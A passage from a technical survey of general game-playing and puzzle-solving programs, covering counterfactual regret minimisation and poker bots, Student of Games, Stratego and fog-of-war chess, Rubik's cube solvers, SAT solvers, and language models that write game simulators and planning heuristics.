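In round 1 Ann calls half the time, so a bluff either loses Bob two chips or wins him one. The average is −0.5, which is better than checking, which always loses one chip. Only betting has a positive total regret, so Bob bluffs every time in round 2. But Ann has also updated her strategy and now calls with every queen and king. Each bluff loses two chips, one more than checking would, so the total regret for checking rises by 1 to 0.75. For round 3 the formula gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), so Bob bluffs a quarter of the time.

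The strategy keeps shifting from round to round, but its average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, where Bob bluffs a third of the time. The upper limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so making the error ten times smaller may take a hundred times as many rounds.

The word "counterfactual" refers to how the algorithm weights the hidden cards. When Ann has the queen and faces a bet, the algorithm weights Bob's possible cards, the jack and the king, by how likely each was to be dealt and how often his current strategy bets with it. It leaves out the probability of Ann's own earlier moves, as though she had set out to reach this point.

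All of this requires only the specification. The algorithm works for any finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, provided the players remember what they have seen and done. But like backward induction, it becomes impractical when the table is too large.

### Programs built for poker

In two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, the table is just small enough. Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved this game in 2015 with a faster variant called CFR+, using about 900 years of processor time. Even an ideal opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from their program. (The big blind is the larger of two forced bets.)

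In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, which gives them up to 20,000 actions. Researchers made the game manageable with abstractions, which are simplified versions of the game that keep most of its strategy. A betting abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, and a card abstraction treats similar hands as identical. The program Libratus, for example, sorted 2.4 billion combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups for the last round of betting.

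Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals in 2017 by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. Brown said in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the result shocked the poker community because an AI had lost a similar contest in 2015. DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and partners in Prague, had beaten professionals shortly before Libratus. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games.

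These programs played better than any human without learning from hands played by humans, but they depended on the structure of poker. Every bet is public, so only the deal is hidden, and two players can hold only about 1.6 million different pairs of hands. According to Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), Pluribus would not have been feasible without optimisations specific to poker. DeepStack used poker heuristics to generate its training data.

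### One algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard

Schmid and colleagues designed Student of Games to work without most of this. Its network receives the public information plus the probability of every private hand for each player, which in hold'em means 1,326 probabilities per player. It then outputs an estimated value for each hand and suggested probabilities for each action.

The search, called growing-tree CFR, alternates between updating regrets and enlarging the tree:

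1. The program starts with a small tree around the current situation.
2. It runs CFR on this tree. Where the tree stops, the network supplies the values.
3. It draws hidden cards from the current probabilities and follows a line of play down the tree. It picks the moves from an equal mixture of AlphaZero's selection formula and the strategy from step 2. It adds the new situation at the end of the line to the tree.
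4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, then chooses its move from the average strategy.

The balance between the two phases depends on the game. In poker, the program enlarged the tree ten times per move and updated its regrets 100 times after each enlargement. In chess, it enlarged the tree up to 60,000 times and updated its regrets once every ten enlargements. It added one follow-up move at a time in chess and Go, where one good move is enough, but added all of them at once in games that call for mixing moves.

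Searching again on every turn creates a risk that chess programs don't face. The program might improve its play against the hands that now seem likely and neglect the others, which an opponent could exploit by reaching that point with a neglected hand. Student of Games therefore starts each search by letting the simulated opponent choose, for each hand, whether to accept the value from the previous search or play on. The new strategy then has to keep every hand from becoming much more valuable to the opponent than before.

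Training resembles AlphaZero's self-play, but the network also learns from situations that never come up in the game itself. The network evaluates many of these during a search. The program saves some of them, solves them with a separate search, and trains the network on the results.

Schmid and colleagues prove a limit on how exploitable the result can be:

exploitability ≤ (5D + 2) × (Fε + NU√(A/T)).

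D is the number of new searches during the game, ε is the network's error, and T is the number of rounds in each search. F and N are the sizes of the tree's edge and interior, U is the largest difference in payoff, and A is the largest number of actions. More rounds per search shrink the second term in the brackets, but only a better network can shrink the first. AlphaZero has no comparable guarantee for games with hidden information.

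The program played all four games well, but specialist programs mostly played better. In chess, with 60,000 simulations for each program, it finished 172 Elo points behind AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring about 27 per cent against it. It also trailed Stockfish 8, a 2016 version, running on 16 processor threads with four seconds per move. In Go it was over 1,100 Elo points stronger than Pachi, a conventional program, but won only 2 of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero that used half as many simulations. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden. The program and AlphaZero had similar computing resources for training, so this comparison is one of the clearest measurements of how much playing strength a program loses by being general.

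In poker the main opponent was Slumbot, the last winner of the annual computer poker competition, which ended in 2018 according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026). Several other programs have also played it:

| Program | Winnings against Slumbot (thousandths of a big blind per hand) |
|---|---|
| Student of Games | 7 ± 3 |
| Modicum | 11 ± 5 |
| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 |
| Supremus | 176 ± 44 |
| GTO Wizard | 194 ± 41 |

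The GTO Wizard figure comes from *PokerSkill* (2026) and the others from Schmid and colleagues. These were separate matches, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 7 and 194 is too large to dismiss. Supremus is an improved DeepStack built for poker, but ReBeL is a fairly general method for games with hidden information, so generality alone doesn't explain the low score.

Student of Games beat PimBot, the best existing specialist program, at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose location is usually hidden. It won 55 per cent of games, even though it ran only 400 simulations per search and PimBot ran 10 million. However, Scotland Yard has attracted far less work than chess or poker, and PimBot won only 34 of 50 games against the version sold for the Nintendo DS.

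Student of Games used the same search and learning method for chess, Go, Scotland Yard and poker, but its developers still adapted it to each game, so it could not have started on a fifth from a rules file alone. For chess and Go, they reused AlphaZero's encoding and network design. For Scotland Yard, they encoded the detectives' positions and tickets. For poker, they used a betting abstraction that allowed only folding, calling and one size of raise. They also chose separate training settings for each game.

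### Stratego and fog-of-war chess

Student of Games has to list every private hand a player might have. That is impossible in Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three at Stratego on the internet platform Gravon. DeepNash later lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at a world championship.

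*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which did not adapt to him. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

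Ataraxos learns by self-play with a policy-gradient method. Such methods tend to cycle between strategies, as if switching from rock to paper to scissors. To counter this, a penalty pulls the strategy towards random play, and both the penalty and the training steps shrink over time. A second network learns from the self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples 1,000 of these predictions, plays each candidate move forward by up to 40 moves, and adjusts its strategy slightly towards the moves that did well. This search added only about 120 Elo points, so most of the skill came from the trained network.

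The same techniques produced the best programs for Barrage Stratego (a faster version with eight pieces a side), the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. The method is therefore quite general, but the Stratego program includes a lot of work specific to that game. Its input includes 455 grids of features, with separate grids for whether a piece has ever threatened, evaded or protected another. The researchers also wrote a fast simulator with special code for the rules against endless chasing, and trained separate networks to arrange the pieces and to move them.

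Fog-of-war chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, presents a different obstacle. Poker programs reason about everything that either player might think the other might know, which in fog-of-war chess can cover 10¹⁸ positions. Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, lists the positions consistent with its observations, usually a million at most, and samples a few hundred of them. It then drops positions that matter only in long chains of "I know that you know". This step isn't always sound in theory, but Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16–4 on ordinary consumer hardware.

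Obscuro's search would work for other games, but its heuristic comes from Stockfish 14 and so draws on decades of work on chess. Zhang and Sandholm tested how much this helped by replacing Stockfish's heuristic with a crude one that counts only pieces and visible squares. The full program scored 82 per cent against the crude version, which still scored 55 per cent against the best earlier program.

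The newest of these results is for Generals.io, an online war game in which players capture territory under a fog of war. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program from random weights for seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier program, which two of the three researchers had trained partly on expert games, reached only the top 25. The new program also had a much faster simulator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping human data.

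Straka and colleagues rewarded the program only for winning. On a full-size map, random players almost never find the enemy base, so the program had nothing to learn from. So they started with the bases a few squares apart and moved them farther apart as play improved. They also gave the network a record of the opponent's total army and land over the last 512 turns, so it could infer what was happening in the fog.

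It is surprising that fairly plain self-play succeeds in these games, because many researchers had thought it unsuitable for hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared methods over 7,000 training runs on five games large enough to be difficult but small enough to measure exploitability exactly. Deep-learning methods based on CFR and other game-theoretic algorithms did no better than generic policy gradients. Sokota co-wrote the study, so the study isn't independent of the Stratego work, but the Generals.io result is consistent with its findings.

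### When the rules don't settle what is best

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, but it gives no such guarantee with three players.

Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a chip. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone showing tails. If you follow the first while the others follow the second, you pay two chips every time, although each of you is playing an equilibrium strategy. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium, and players break even on average when everyone does it. But if the other two secretly agree to match each other, you will differ from them half the time and lose an average of one chip per game. The rules don't specify which equilibrium the others will follow or whether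 they will cooperate.

The problem can also arise when nothing is hidden. In a three-player board game, a player who can no longer win may still decide which of the others does. Every move is worth the same to that player, so backward induction gives no unique value for the position. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the best search method for such games is unsettled. Pluribus showed that methods based on equilibrium can beat professionals at six-player poker, but poker forbids players from cooperating, so the result doesn't necessarily carry over to games that encourage alliances.

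Cooperation raises a similar difficulty. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. A pair of Ataraxos players averaged 24.65 points out of 25, but each was playing with a copy of itself. Two copies can share conventions about what a hint means, while a human partner may use different conventions that the rules also allow.

Even with two players, equilibrium play is best only if the aim is to be safe against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy breaks even on average against someone who always picks rock, while paper wins every game. In Kuhn poker, if Bob never bluffs, Ann should fold whenever she has a queen and he bets. The equilibrium strategy calls a third of the time and loses an extra chip with each call. The rules don't describe how Bob plays, so Ann has to watch him to find out that he never bluffs, and what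 she sees is sensory data. If she starts folding every queen, he can exploit this by bluffing.

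## How do general solvers do on Rubik's cube and other puzzles?

A puzzle has no opponent, so a solver only has to find moves that lead to the goal. Even so, general programs have very mixed results. On Rubik's cube, general-purpose planners fail on nearly every well-mixed position, while programs that learn from the rules can solve them all but sometimes take more turns than necessary. People normally use general solvers for Sudoku, timetables and circuit design.

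### Why the cube defeats familiar methods

AlphaZero could start from random play because even a random game of chess produces a result to learn from. But random turns almost never solve a Rubik's cube. After a long scramble, all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions are about equally likely, so a program making a billion random turns per second would take around 1,400 years, on average, to reach the solved one.

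It is also hard to see how close a position is to the solution. In a position called the superflip, every piece is in its proper place but the twelve edge pieces are flipped. The superflip takes 20 turns to solve, the most any position needs, while a cube five turns from solved can look completely mixed up.

General Problem Solver, the 1957 program that worked by removing differences between the current state and the goal, is little help with Rubik's cube. Korf (1982), in *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube*, explained that the program needs subgoals it can achieve one after another without undoing earlier ones. Nobody knows such a list for the cube, because every known strategy temporarily disturbs pieces that are already right. Getting one turn closer to the solution would qualify as a subgoal, but the only known way to measure the distance was exhaustive search.

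Korf's program learned macros instead. These are fixed sequences of turns that solve one more piece and, by the end, restore all the pieces solved before. To find them, the program searched outward from the solved cube for pairs of sequences that send the same few pieces to the same places. Doing one sequence and then reversing the other leaves those pieces where they started. After about 15 minutes the program had a full table of 238 macros and could solve any cube without further search. Its solutions averaged about 90 turns, fewer than most people need.

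### Solvers built for the cube

Most specialised solvers rely on group theory, the mathematics of operations that can be combined and reversed. Herbert Kociemba's algorithm, for example, first brings the cube into one of 19.5 billion positions that can be solved without quarter-turns of four of the six faces. It then solves the cube without using those quarter-turns. Each of these two steps requires a far smaller search than solving the whole cube at once. In tests reported in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018), the algorithm solved every cube in under a second.

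Kociemba's solutions are short but not always the shortest. Korf (1997) was the first to find the shortest solutions to randomly scrambled cubes, in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*. He needed an admissible heuristic, one that never overestimates the number of turns left, and he got it from a simplified version of the puzzle.

A pattern database stores the fewest turns needed to solve part of the cube from each arrangement of that part. The eight corner pieces, for example, have 88,179,840 possible arrangements, and a program can find the number for each by working outward from the solved state. Any solution of the full cube also solves its corners, so if the corners need nine turns, the whole cube needs at least nine. Korf built one database for the corners and one for each half of the edges, and used the largest of the three numbers. Adding them could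 overestimate the turns needed, because a single turn moves corners and edges together. The databases took about an hour to compute and filled 82 megabytes.

The search looks for a solution within a fixed number of turns and raises the limit by one each time it fails. It abandons a sequence once the turns made so far plus the heuristic exceed the limit. With a limit of 17, for example, it abandons a position reached after ten turns if the corners need eight more. The first solution it finds must be a shortest one, since it has already ruled out everything shorter. Korf solved ten random cubes, six of which needed 18 turns. He estimated that a complete search to that depth would take just under four weeks. With a simpler heuristic based on how far each edge piece was from its solved position, it would have taken over 250 years.

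Pattern databases also work for other puzzles, but they don't scale well. Korf conjectured that the search examines about n/m positions, where n is the number of positions in the puzzle and m is the number of table entries. For his cubes this predicts 250 billion, and the actual average was 353 billion. *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics* (Holte, 2014) examines how this relationship limits the method on larger problems. The 4 × 4 × 4 cube has about 7.4 × 10⁴⁵ positions, so even with a trillion table entries, the formula predicts that the search would examine about 7 × 10³³ positions.

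A different approach settled how many turns the worst position needs. Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010), in *God's Number is 20*, divided all the positions into 2.2 billion sets. Turning a cube upside down or mirroring it doesn't make it harder to solve, and they used arguments like this to reduce the number of sets to about 56 million. They already knew that one position, the superflip, needs 20 turns, so for every other position they only had to find a solution of 20 turns or fewer, which is about 500 times faster than finding the shortest. The computation still took about 35 years of processor time. *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric* gives the corresponding limit when a half-turn counts as two turns.

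### Training backwards from the solved cube

DeepCubeA, from the University of California, Irvine, gets around the problem of never reaching the goal by starting there. Agostinelli, McAleer and Shmakov (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, made each training position by giving a solved cube between 1 and 30 random turns. A neural network learns to estimate J(s), the number of quarter-turns needed to solve position s. Training moves its estimate towards

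J′(s) = 1 + the smallest J(s′) among the 12 positions s′ one turn away,

with J fixed at 0 for the solved cube. If the best neighbour of a position has an estimate of 6.2, the target for that position is 7.2. As in AlphaZero's training, reliable estimates spread backwards from the end, which here is the solved cube. The network has to generalise, because its 10 billion training examples cover at most one position in four billion. Training took 36 hours on eight graphics processors.

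To solve a cube, DeepCubeA uses weighted A* search. It keeps a list of positions it has reached and repeatedly extends those with the lowest value of

f(s) = 0.6 × g(s) + J(s),

where g(s) is the number of turns made so far. Suppose position X is 4 turns in with an estimated 15 to go, and Y is 10 turns in with an estimated 10 to go. X promises the shorter solution, 19 turns against 20. But X scores 17.4 and Y scores 16, so the search extends Y, which seems closer to the end. This usually saves time at the cost of some longer solutions.

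DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes. It found a shortest solution for 60.3 per cent of them, and its solutions were two turns longer than necessary for 36.4 per cent and four turns longer for the rest. Rokicki's solver, which combines group theory with 182 gigabytes of tables, always finds a shortest solution, and took 2.2 seconds on average compared with 24 for DeepCubeA. On the three known positions that need 26 quarter-turns, DeepCubeA found shortest solutions in about 19 seconds, while Rokicki's solver took nearly four hours but also proved that nothing shorter exists. DeepCubeA can't prove this, because its heuristic overestimates the distance for about a third of positions. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) describes an attempt to train networks that don't overestimate.

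The same method also solved every test case of the sliding-tile puzzles with 15, 24, 35 and 48 tiles. With 24 tiles, it found a shortest solution 97 per cent of the time and took 19 seconds, compared with over an hour for a solver based on pattern databases. It also solved every test case of Lights Out, where pressing a light switches its neighbours too, and of Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets.

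People still had to write code for each puzzle's moves and the network's input, and choose the length of the training scrambles and the search settings. In Sokoban, a player can't pull a box back out of a corner, so the researchers generated training positions with a reversed game in which boxes are pulled instead of pushed. The method also needs a known goal to start from. Chess doesn't provide one, because checkmate can occur in an enormous number of positions.

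### The same cubes in a planner

A planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions from a formal description of the actions and a goal. Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), much as game-playing programs read GDL. *On Solving the Rubik's Cube with Domain-Independent Planners Using Standard Representations* (Muppasani, Pallagani and colleagues, 2023) gives the first PDDL description of the 3 × 3 × 3 cube. The researchers gave 200 scrambled cubes to two planners, Fast Downward and Scorpion, with 30 minutes and 3.5 gigabytes of memory for each cube. They also tried an existing description in another planning language, SAS+.

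| Heuristic | Cubes solved from PDDL | Cubes solved from SAS+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 66 |
| Number of unmet goals | 85 | 87 |
| FF (assumes that a fact, once true, stays true) | 113 | 123 |
| Pattern databases, patterns chosen by people | 78 | 123 |
| Pattern databases, patterns chosen by the planner | 73 | 120 |

DeepCubeA, with its own encoding, solved all 200 cubes. None of the planners solved a cube that needed more than 13 turns, and by Rokicki and colleagues' counts, only about one position in 75,000 is within 13 turns of solved. The planners therefore have almost no chance of solving a properly scrambled cube under these limits. DeepCubeA had the advantage of training on the cube for a long time beforehand.

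The puzzle's description made a large difference to how well the pattern databases worked. The SAS+ description has 20 variables, one for each movable piece, and each variable has 24 possible values. Fast Downward turned the PDDL description, which records the colours at each place, into 480 yes-or-no variables. When the planner chose its own patterns, it used up to three variables at a time. Three corner pieces can be arranged in 24 × 21 × 18 = 9,072 ways, whereas three yes-or-no variables have at most eight combinations. A table with eight entries gives little information about the distance to the goal, which probably explains most of the difference. Both descriptions contain the same rules, but the person who wrote the SAS+ version also supplied the division into pieces.

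Muppasani and colleagues also make a misleading comparison of solution quality. They report that when the description allowed half-turns, all the planners' solutions to these cubes were optimal, against only 18 per cent of DeepCubeA's. But their test checked only whether some of the turns could be merged, so a solution could pass and still be longer than necessary. They had also trained DeepCubeA on quarter-turns alone, so it made two quarter-turns where one half-turn would do, and the test counted this as a fault. On another set of cubes, scrambled with quarter-turns only, DeepCubeA passed 78.5 per cent of the time.

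Planners do better with macros like those that Korf's early program learned. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020) describes a program that searches for sequences of turns that change as little of the cube as possible, then adds them to the planner's list of actions. With these macros, the planner was nearly as efficient as it was with sequences from expert speedcubers. A program can thus make up for some weaknesses in a puzzle's description by working on it before planning.

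### Larger cubes

Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, describe a simpler training method. They scramble a solved cube with k random turns and teach a network to predict k. Because random turns can undo one another, k is often larger than the true distance to the solved cube. But k tends to rise with that distance, and the search only needs to rank positions by how close they are.

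Their program uses beam search, which looks at all the neighbours of the current positions, keeps the W that seem closest to the goal, and repeats. On DeepCubeA's test cubes, it found a shortest solution 75.4 per cent of the time with W at about 262,000 and 97.3 per cent with W at about 17 million. Taking the best answer from 26 separately trained networks raised this to 98.4 per cent. Beyond a certain point, more training data made little difference, so most of the improvement came from more search.

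The program also beat specialised work on larger cubes. In a 2023 contest on the data-science site Kaggle, over a thousand teams had competed to find short solutions. Chervov and colleagues improved on the best entry for every 4 × 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 × 5 cube in the contest:

| Cube | Average of the best contest entries | Chervov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 53.49 turns | 46.51 turns |
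| 5 × 5 × 5 | 96.58 turns | 92.16 turns |

This is one of the best results for a general method on any puzzle. The code accepts any puzzle whose moves rearrange a fixed set of pieces, and the only information it is given about the cube is how each turn rearranges the stickers. However, people chose the maximum length of the training scrambles for each cube size. The 5 × 5 × 5 result also used 69 networks, some of which failed on several of the cubes. *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (2026) describes a different training method that gives better results on the 4 × 4 × 4 cube when the beam is narrow. With the widest beam tested, its solutions were slightly worse, but it took 51 seconds per cube instead of 331.

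For very large cubes, solvers based on human mathematics are still ahead. A common trick is to do one sequence of turns, A, then another, B, then undo A and undo B. If A and B affect only a few pieces in common, almost all the other pieces return to their places. *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37+o(1) of Optimal* (Mrzyglocki, Rokicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that uses such sequences on many pieces at once. For large n, it solves any n × n × n cube in about 30.5 × n²/log₂ n turns, and almost all positions need at least 1/2.37 of that number. It outperforms other solvers from about n = 840, where the cube has over four million pieces. Chervov and colleagues' method needs new networks for every size of cube, and they went only as far as n = 5.

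### Where general solvers are the normal tool

A SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") takes a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause requires at least one of several statements about the variables to be true, and the solver searches for values that satisfy every clause. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a program can quickly translate any problem into this form if its solutions are easy to check. A single SAT solver can therefore take a very wide range of puzzles as input.

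Take a small Sudoku with four rows, four columns and four 2 × 2 boxes, each of which must contain the digits 1 to 4. Let x(r,c,d) mean that the cell in row r and column c holds the digit d. Here are three of the clauses that involve the top left cell:

| Clause | In plain words |
|---|---|
| x(1,1,1) or x(1,1,2) or x(1,1,3) or x(1,1,4) | The cell holds at least one digit. |
| not x(1,1,1) or not x(1,1,2) | The cell does not hold both 1 and 2. |
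| not x(1,1,1) or not x(1,4,1) | The top row does not have a 1 at both ends. |

All the other clauses have one of these three forms. Suppose the puzzle starts with a 1 at the right end of the top row, so x(1,4,1) is true. The last clause in the table then forces x(1,1,1) to be false. If there is also a 2 further down the left column and a 3 elsewhere in the top left box, similar clauses rule out 2 and 3. Only x(1,1,4) can satisfy the first clause, so the top left cell holds a 4. A full 9 × 9 Sudoku needs 729 variables and fewer than 12,000 clauses, and a modern solver typically solves it in a fraction of a second.

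When these deductions run out, the solver guesses a value and continues. If it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. If only two of thirty guesses caused the contradiction, for example, the solver will never try those two together again. Each new clause follows from the rules, so the solver accumulates facts about the puzzle as it works.

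Chip designers use the same technique to check that a simplified circuit still does what the original did. They write both circuits as clauses, give them the same inputs, and add the condition that the outputs differ. Any solution the solver finds is an input that exposes an error. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the circuits agree on every input. Testing each input separately would be impractical for a circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers, because they have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations.

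For scheduling, people often use constraint solvers, which work in a similar way but allow variables such as start times. To keep two jobs from using a machine at once, the user states that one must end before the other starts, in either order. Every factory and school has its own mix of such conditions, which may change from week to week, so it is rarely worth writing a new solver for each schedule.

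### Why Sudoku is easier than the cube

The size of the description doesn't explain the difference. A SAT solver could search for a cube solution of at most 20 turns using variables that record the state of each piece at the start and after each turn. With 20 movable pieces, 24 possible states per piece and 21 points in time, that takes 20 × 24 × 21 = 10,080 variables, plus a few hundred for the choice of turns, which is small by the standards of circuit checking.

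How soon a wrong choice leads to a contradiction matters more. Each digit in a Sudoku immediately rules out that digit in 20 other cells, so a bad guess often fails within a few steps. On the cube, every turn is legal and moves eight pieces. A bad first turn rules out almost nothing until few turns are left, and by then the number of possible sequences is enormous. Two other planning heuristics did poorly for a related reason, according to Muppasani and colleagues. The heuristics rely on the conditions that an action requires, and the cube's turns have none.

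SAT solvers can also struggle with problems that look easy. Suppose eleven cells must all hold different numbers but only ten numbers are available. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but a standard SAT solver has to work through a huge number of cases if the clauses only forbid equal numbers in each pair of cells. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with the kind of reasoning these solvers use, the proof grows exponentially with the number of cells. A constraint solver with a built-in "all different" rule can count the cells and the numbers and stop immediately. Its builders supplied that rule before they saw the puzzle, but whoever writes the puzzle for the solver still has to use it.

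## Can a language model write the specialised solver from the rules?

A SAT solver needs someone to turn the puzzle into clauses, and DeepCubeA needed someone to program each puzzle's moves. Language models, networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now do much of this work. Given a rulebook, a model can write a simulator, a heuristic or a complete game-playing program, which then plays without further help. These programs do well on small games and many planning puzzles, but they still lose to mature engines at chess and Go.

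### Choosing moves directly

The simplest way to use a language model is to show it the rules and the position and ask for a move. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, tested this on games nobody had played before. They had OpenAI's model o1 invent 1,000 two-player games and write the code for each. After they removed games that crashed, ran too long or failed other checks, 126 remained, which form the benchmark gg-bench. In one of them, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime scores its own value, while any other number also gives points to the opponent.

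The opponents were small neural networks that had trained by self-play on the game's code for up to a million steps. They simulated 100 games before each move. The language models received the rules, the position and a list of legal moves. GPT-4o won 9 per cent of its games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 10 per cent, and o1 won 36 per cent. These models are old, and newer ones may do much better.

The opponents were weaker than the best available. For each game, Verma and colleagues saved the network at four stages of training, found the pair with the most one-sided results, and used the loser as the opponent. The winner beat it in 91 per cent of games on average. A short period of self-play therefore produced much better players than o1 on these games. The comparison somewhat favours self-play, because the researchers kept only games in which one stage clearly beat another.

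### Writing the simulator

A language model that chooses moves directly has to keep track of the rules and plan ahead at the same time. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave the planning to a conventional search program. Their language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only had to write the simulator, which they call a code world model. It works like this:

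1. The agent plays five games with random moves and records what happens.
2. Gemini reads the rules in ordinary English, together with these records, and writes Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, what each player sees, the end of the game and the score.
3. A test program replays the recorded games through the code. Each step becomes a test: does the code predict the same next position, the same legal moves and the same score?
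4. If a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and rewrites the code. The system keeps several versions and usually works on the ones that pass the most tests. It stops when one version passes everything or after 500 attempts.
5. Monte Carlo tree search plays the game using the finished code, with 1,000 simulations per move.

For games with hidden cards, Gemini also writes a function that takes what a player has seen and returns a complete history that could have led to it. The test program can replay that history to check that it produces the same observations. A match shows that the history is possible, but not how likely it is. Likelihood matters in a game like poker, where a bet changes the odds of each hand.

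The researchers used ten games and invented four of them for the study, so that Gemini could not have seen their code. Gemini wrote simulators that passed every test for all five games of perfect information. Connect Four took two attempts on average, and a new variant of chess took about five. The one clear failure was gin rummy, whose scoring has many stages. After 500 attempts, the code still failed about a fifth of its tests.

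The table shows the results for the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 200 matches per opponent. "Gemini" is the same model choosing moves directly, and "true code" is the same search with a correct simulator.

| Game | Against Gemini (won–lost–drawn) | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Against true code (won–lost–drawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Connect Four | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
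| Backgammon | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 166–26–8 | 16 | 17–10–173 |
| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 68–118–14 | 16 | 51–133–16 |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their agent matches or beats Gemini in nine of the ten games, but the forfeits make this less impressive. Players were not told which moves were legal, and they forfeited if they failed to make a legal one. The backgammon and chess results therefore show mainly that Gemini could not keep to the rules. Being able to do so is a real advantage of having a simulator, but it is little evidence of better strategy. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are better evidence, since Gemini played nearly all of those games to the end and lost.

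Lehrach and colleagues also write that neither their agent nor an opponent using the true code clearly wins in any of the perfect-information games. Their detailed figures contradict this for backgammon, where the agent lost 185 of 200 games even though its simulators agreed with the real game on 99.9 per cent of test moves.

### When a wrong simulator passes its tests

The paper doesn't explain the backgammon result. One possibility is that the few errors affected the results of games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) showed that this can happen in a small war game with an extra rule that decides some games by material when the move limit is reached. The rule settles only 2.5 per cent of random games, but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator without the rule passed its tests perfectly and was right about more than 98 per cent of the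 positions reached in the search, but it scored 40.4 per cent over 4,800 games, compared with 49.5 per cent for a correct simulator.

If a rule comes up in a share r of random games, the chance that N random test games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the cost of not having the rule:

expected loss = cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

Missing the rule loses 0.091 points per game. With five test games, as in Lehrach and colleagues' study, the chance of missing it is 0.975⁵, or 88 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.08 points per game. With 100 test games, the chance falls to 8 per cent and the expected loss to 0.007. Better players can expose faults in fewer test games. In another game, 2,000 random test games found no fault in a simulator that then lost every match. Replacing one of them with a game played by a competent program exposed the error.

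In these experiments the simulator was wrong because Aguilar Martín had left the rule out of the text. The models he tested translated the rules they were given correctly, but did not infer the missing rule from examples, even those he chose to show it. This is a serious problem for the approach because rulebooks written for people often leave gaps that a GDL description would not.

### Writing the heuristic

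A planner already has a formal description of the puzzle, so it doesn't need a new simulator. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write the heuristic instead. The prompt contained the puzzle's description in PDDL, two sample tasks, heuristics for two other puzzles and a list of common mistakes. They requested 25 heuristics for each puzzle, tested them all on training tasks and kept the best. A bad heuristic can only slow the search down, because the planner still checks that every action is legal.

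In Blocksworld, for example, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. For each block in the wrong place, the heuristic that DeepSeek R1 wrote adds 1, plus 2 for every block on top of it. A misplaced block under three others adds 7. This often overestimates the number of actions needed, since a block that sits on two misplaced blocks counts twice, but it still guides the search towards the goal. The largest test task had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in the largest training task.

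Corrêa and colleagues compared the result with six standard heuristics in Fast Downward, the planner from the Rubik's cube tests, and with the best method for learning a heuristic from training tasks. Each puzzle had 90 test tasks, with 30 minutes per task. In each row, the second column gives the best of the six standard heuristics.

| Puzzle | Best standard heuristic | Learned heuristic | Written by DeepSeek R1 |
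|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 44 | 72 | 66 |
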